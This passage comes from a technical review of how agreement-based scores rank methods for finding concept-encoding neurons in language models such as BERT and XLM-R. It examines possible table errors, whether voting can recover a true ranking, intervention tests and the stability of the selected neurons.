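Another possible explanation is the scale of the activations. Fan and colleagues use the same penalty strength, 0.01, at every layer. If activations are smaller at the last layer, a probe needs larger weights to make the same predictions, and the penalty restricts it more. Lasso might then give weight to fewer than 50 neurons, and the rest of its top 50 would be in arbitrary order, which would reduce its agreement with other methods. A stronger L2 penalty instead moves Ridge's ranking closer to the absolute form of Probeless, so Ridge's agreement would increase.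 Measuring the correlations between neurons and counting the neurons to which Lasso gives weight at each layer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Some of the published numbers for the last layer are unreliable. In the AvgOverlap tables, five of the seven layer-12 values for BERT are identical to those for XLM-R: 0.023 for Random, 0.183 for Gaussian, 0.245 for LCA, 0.243 for Lasso and 0.346 for Probeless. Two models are very unlikely to match to three decimal places on all five, so someone probably copied values from one table into the other.

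The BERT column is probably the wrong one. BERT's average AvgOverlap for Probeless is 0.269, and its values at layers 1 and 6 are 0.262 and 0.303, so the value at layer 12 should be about 0.24, not 0.346. The NeuronVote tables have different values for each model and still show the drop, so the finding doesn't depend on the suspect column.

The Gaussian method's scores on XLM-R are also odd. Its NeuronVote is 0.118, 0.135 and 0.153 at layers 1, 6 and 12, the three layers reported in the main text. At the other ten layers it is between 0.032 and 0.051, not far above chance. Nothing about the model explains the difference, so the values may come from separate runs. The method's AvgOverlap on XLM-R stays near 0.18 at all 13 layers, which is hard to reconcile with a NeuronVote of 0.03.

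### Scoring a new method

To demonstrate how researchers could use the scores, Fan and colleagues introduce a seventh method called MeanSelect:

R(n, C) = (μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)) / (n_max − n_min)

The numerator is the Probeless score as the paper prints it, and the denominator is the range of the neuron's activations on words in the concept. A neuron ranks highly if its mean activation is higher on the concept than elsewhere and its activations on the concept stay close together. For example, a neuron whose mean is 0.7 higher on the concept scores 0.1 if its activations there span a range of 7. A neuron whose mean is only 0.3 higher scores 0.3 if its range is 1. Probeless would rank the first neuron higher.

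Dividing by a neuron's range corrects for differences in scale, which Probeless does not do, but it makes the score depend heavily on extreme values. A single word with an unusually high activation can double the range and halve the score, even if the concept has thousands of other examples.

On BERT, MeanSelect has a NeuronVote of 0.464, 0.476 and 0.402 at layers 1, 6 and 12, compared with about 0.02 for Random. Fan and colleagues take this agreement with the other methods as a reason for confidence in MeanSelect. But MeanSelect is close to a rescaled Probeless, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. MeanSelect overlaps more with Probeless than with any other method, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising. They put more weight on its overlap with LCA and Lasso. However, those two already agree closely with Probeless, so a variant of Probeless would be likely to agree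 with them too.

MeanSelect fares quite differently on the two scores. At layer 1 of BERT, its NeuronVote is lower than that of Probeless (0.464 against 0.497), but its AvgOverlap is much higher (0.351 against 0.262). Its AvgOverlap is also higher than that of all six original methods at every BERT layer from 0 to 11. Part of the reason may be that the methods voting on MeanSelect included a closely related one, while Fan and colleagues scored Probeless without MeanSelect among the voters.

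MeanSelect also loses agreement at the last layer. On RoBERTa, its agreement falls from 0.451 at layer 6 to 0.328 at layer 12, while that of Probeless falls only from 0.589 to 0.580. The two formulas differ only in the division by range, so that division probably causes most of the extra drop. It would have this effect if some last-layer neurons had much wider ranges than others. Correlation between neurons would not by itself produce such differences in range.

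## Does agreement show that a method is right?

Fan and colleagues base their scores on the hypothesis that neurons found by many methods are more informative than others. Agreement can rule out chance. If six methods each picked 30 of a layer's 768 neurons at random, fewer than one neuron on average would appear in three or more of the lists. But methods can also agree because they share a source of error. All six use activations for the same labelled words. If "said" made up a large share of the past-tense examples, a neuron that responds only to that word could rank highly under every method without representing the past tense.

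Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that methods that always produce nearly the same ranking can form a "lobby", which lowers the score of any method that disagrees with them. They acknowledge too that a new method that finds an entirely different set of neurons would score low, whether or not its choices were good. For example, suppose three of six methods return the same list, and the other three return lists that share no neurons with any other. Each method in the lobby has an AvgOverlap of 2/5, or 0.4, while the others score 0, even if one of them is right.

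Dalvi and colleagues hope to reduce both problems by including many methods with different theoretical bases. With that variety, they consider the second problem "more theoretical than practical". They also expect that comparing the methods in pairs will reveal any lobby.

### Do the top three methods form a lobby?

In the paper's appendix, Fan and colleagues compared Probeless with LCA, Lasso and the IoU method in turn, each time recalculating NeuronVote with every combination of the other four methods as voters. When only one method votes, the pooled ranking is that method's list, so NeuronVote is the intersection over union of that list and the list being scored. The single-voter results therefore give the overlap for 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, though the tables don't name the model or layer.

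| | LCA | Lasso | Ridge | IoU method | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.110 |
| LCA | | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
| Lasso | | | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.092 |
| Ridge | | | | 0.160 | not given |
| IoU method | | | | | 0.085 |

(One of the appendix tables has the wrong labels and lists the IoU method as its own voter. Its Probeless scores match the Lasso and LCA rows of the other two tables, so the figures above use corrected labels.)

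Probeless, LCA and Lasso have agreement scores between 0.449 and 0.524 with each other, and no other pair exceeds 0.274. The three could be raising one another's results, since each agrees closely with two of the five methods that vote on it. Ridge, the IoU method and the Gaussian method have no such close match.

The similarity between Probeless and LCA was already known. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from Probeless, the Gaussian method and a variant of LCA, and found that the Probeless and LCA lists usually overlapped most. They thought this reasonable because both methods are meant to find the neurons that best separate the classes, Probeless using averages and LCA using a classifier. Because they share this aim, the two methods are less independent than they appear from their formulas.

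The same comparison gives the consensus hypothesis some support. In every configuration, the three rankings had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance, even though the Gaussian method selects neurons very differently.

### Changing the voters

LCA beats Probeless with 3 of the 15 sets of voters, and all three include Lasso.

| Voters | Probeless | LCA |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.449 | 0.516 |
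| Lasso and Gaussian | 0.272 | 0.275 |
| Lasso and Ridge | 0.404 | 0.410 |

Fan and colleagues describe the two methods' results in these cases as comparable. That is true of the last two, but when Lasso is the only voter, the gap between the two methods is larger than with any other set of voters. Probeless leads with all seven sets that exclude Lasso and with five of the eight that include it. Including a closely related method among the voters can therefore change which method wins, but usually doesn't.

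Probeless also scores higher than Lasso and the IoU method with every set of voters. Even when LCA is the only voter, Probeless scores slightly higher than Lasso (0.524 against 0.516), although Lasso is more similar to LCA.

A fairer comparison counts only votes from methods outside the group that may be inflating each other's scores. With Ridge and the Gaussian method voting, Probeless scores 0.202, LCA 0.174, Lasso 0.170 and the IoU method 0.136. The top three keep their order and their lead without each other's votes, so mutual support may inflate their scores but doesn't fully explain their ranking.

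This is good evidence that Probeless is the most typical of these methods. That could be because it is accurate, or because its results have less random variation, since averages over many words are steadier than the weights of a trained probe. Its agreement with linear probes could also come from the difference in means, which Probeless measures and linear probes partly rely on.

### When does voting recover a true ranking?

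Xu, Anguita and colleagues studied this question for image classifiers in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026). The explanations rank patches of an image by how much they influence the classifier's decision. The team combined ten explanation methods using several voting rules, including the Borda count, which NeuronVote is based on.

Voting rules of this kind come with two assumptions. One is that the voters produce their rankings independently. The other is that the rankings scatter around a true ranking π* in a particular way:

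P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

Here d is the distance between a voter's ranking π and the true one, and γ controls how tightly the rankings cluster. A ranking becomes exponentially less likely as d grows.

Xu and colleagues scored each explanation by masking its top 20 patches and measuring the effect on the classifier. They compared the best single explanation with a Borda vote among all the explanations, and with a vote among only those that fitted the scatter assumption. The table gives the scores (lower is better) for a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images.

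| Explanation | ImageNet | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Borda vote, all explanations | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda vote, filtered explanations | 0.31 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet, an unfiltered vote did slightly worse than the best single explanation, and a filtered vote did better. But the filtered vote did not do better on a related ImageNet measure, based on whether predictions change after masking, where it scored 0.37 and the best single explanation scored 0.34.

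Xu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well voting worked between classifiers trained on separate parts of the data and classifiers trained on the same data. This is only partly reassuring for neuron rankings, because the experiment varied the classifiers' training data, while a lobby comes from similarity between the ranking methods.

The assumption that methods scatter around a true ranking is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues themselves argue that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept. If so, there is no single true ranking. For example, Probeless ranks near-copies of a neuron together, while the Gaussian method tends to skip them in favor of neurons that add new information. Both choices are reasonable, and a vote between them mostly reflects how many methods of each type someone included.

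Nobody can directly check the assumption about how the methods' rankings scatter around the true ranking, because the true ranking is unknown. Xu and colleagues measured distances from the combined ranking instead. If all the methods had the same bias, their rankings could scatter as assumed around an incorrect ranking and still pass the test.

Search engine researchers have dealt with a similar problem, but with correct answers available. Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan proposed a way to evaluate search systems without human judgments of which documents are relevant. Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (2003), note that the method's results correlated with evaluations that used such judgments, and they tried to explain the correlation by looking at how similar the systems' results were. The correlation shows that evaluation without correct answers can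 work across a group of systems. It is less informative about a single unusual system, which is the case that worries Fan and colleagues.

Voting can also produce a new ranking instead of grading existing ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses a Borda-style count to combine the rankings from two methods of selecting neurons in a large language model, then masks neurons according to the combined ranking. It attributes that ranking's advantage to neurons on which both methods agree. The study uses agreement only to choose the neurons, and its evidence comes from masking them.

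### What happens when researchers change the neurons?

Antverg and Belinkov tested rankings by changing neurons and checking the model's output, without a vote or a classifier. To test Spanish gender, for example, they took a word's activations at one layer and shifted the top-ranked neurons in the direction of the average for the other gender, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. The remaining layers then produced a predicted word. They counted a change as a success only if the word kept its dictionary form but switched the property being tested. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" would be a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" would not.

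At layer 2 of multilingual BERT, shifting 50 Probeless neurons changed the gender and nothing else in 37 percent of predictions. LCA did this in 29 percent with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian method in 25 percent with 80. Another 12 percent of the predictions with Probeless were wrong in some other way, so some of its neurons also affect other properties. The type of intervention makes a large difference. When Antverg and Belinkov set the same 50 Probeless neurons to zero, no predictions changed in the intended way and only 1 percent were wrong in any way.

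They ran the shifting test on 24 combinations of language, property and layer, in English, Spanish and French. For each ranking, they recorded the success rate at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping much. The table shows how often each ranking had the highest rate.

| Model | Probeless | LCA | Gaussian | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
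| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The single-language models include the same English BERT that Fan and colleagues studied. For English tense on that model, LCA had the highest success rate at all three layers tested (0.49, 0.55 and 0.59, against 0.47, 0.50 and 0.55 for Probeless), but it needed 40 to 70 neurons, while Probeless needed 20 or 30. This is consistent with the near tie between the two methods' NeuronVote scores on BERT.

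The interventions mostly put these three methods in the same order as the vote. This is the best available evidence that agreement is related to whether a method is right, particularly since classifier accuracy had favoured the Gaussian ranking for small sets of neurons. However, the interventions cover only three of the six methods, leaving out Lasso, Ridge and the IoU method.

The test is also biased towards Probeless. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. For a property with two values, no other choice of 50 neurons would produce a larger total shift. Some of Probeless's advantage may therefore come from making a bigger change to the model rather than from finding neurons that matter more. Fan and colleagues criticised the classifier test for the same kind of resemblance between a ranking method and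 its evaluation.

### Neurons with a known function

Fan and colleagues consider it impractical to establish the correct neurons for each concept. For some neurons, though, training determines which concept they stand for. For example, each neuron in the final layer of an image classifier stands for one class, such as a type of animal.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used neurons like these in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) to test measures of how well a text description fits a neuron. A good measure should score every correct pair of neuron and description higher than any incorrect pair. In the table's first column of results, 1 means that the measure always does this, and a value close to 0 is what chance would produce. For the second column, they ran a separate check, removing half of a concept's labels at random and counting how often the score fell noticeably, as it should.

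| Measure | Separating correct from incorrect pairs | Score falls with half the labels missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 99% |
| Intersection over union | 0.81 | 94% |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.70 | 60% |

The last measure uses the formula that Fan and colleagues' paper gives for Probeless, and intersection over union is the formula behind the IoU method. Here, the formula from the method with the most agreement does worse than the formula from a method with much less agreement.

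Missing labels affect the difference between means much less than they affect intersection over union. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0.9 on the 1,742 past-tense verbs and 0.2 on the other 38,395 words. If half the verbs lose their labels at random, the mean over the verbs still labeled stays at about 0.9. The mean over all other words rises to about 0.22, so the difference drops from 0.70 to 0.68. For a neuron that is highly active on exactly the past-tense verbs, the same loss of labels would reduce intersection over union from 1 to 0.5.

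These results don't transfer directly to neuron rankings, because Oikarinen and colleagues start with a neuron and look for the best description, while Fan and colleagues start with a concept and look for the best neurons. In the second task, it may even help that missing labels barely affect Probeless, because its ranking would change little if the annotation were incomplete.

The study shows that correct answers are available for some neurons, which weakens the claim that ground truth is unavailable. But Fan and colleagues study the internal layers of language models, where nobody assigned the neurons a function. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a study of image models, similarly argues that comparing final-layer neurons with the correct labels cannot show whether descriptions of neurons one layer earlier are accurate. Final-layer neurons are also an easy case, since each one represents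 its class alone. A method could find them all and still fail on a concept that a group of neurons represents jointly.

### Stability across data

Agreement between methods is different from the stability of a single method, which is how consistently it chooses the same neurons when the data change. Antverg and Belinkov measured something close to stability by comparing the neurons each method chose for different languages. For grammatical number at layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the top 100 Probeless neurons for Spanish and French had 70 in common, against 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian method rarely chose the same neurons for different languages.

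Instability can lower a method's agreement score, because neurons that enter its list by chance seldom appear in other methods' lists. Fan and colleagues don't report how much each ranking changes with the sample of words, so instability could partly explain the Gaussian method's low score.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, examined stability in much larger models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their method looks for neurons that contribute strongly and steadily to a layer's output across many examples of a task. These neurons are units inside a layer's components, not positions in its output vector. Changing the method's statistical settings over a wide range hardly affected which neurons ranked in the top 1 percent (intersection over union of at least 0.98), but the amount of data did matter. The researchers chose feed-forward neurons using different numbers of programming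 problems, then measured how much more switching those neurons off harmed programming than other abilities. The results were uneven with small and medium-sized samples and best with all 378 problems.

A stable choice of neurons can still be wrong for the concept. A method that always picked the neurons with the largest activations, whatever the task, would be perfectly stable. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of neurons for mathematics, programming and ordinary text, and found that some were selected for all three. These made up about 8.5 percent of the neurons selected for at least one of the three in the feed-forward components, and 26 percent in the attention components.

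They therefore excluded neurons that also ranked highly on ordinary text, and tested the rest by setting them to zero. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing the top 1 percent of feed-forward neurons for programming reduced accuracy from 82 to 3 percent on the Python problems used to select the neurons, and from 84 to 1 percent on a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less, from 94 to 85 percent.
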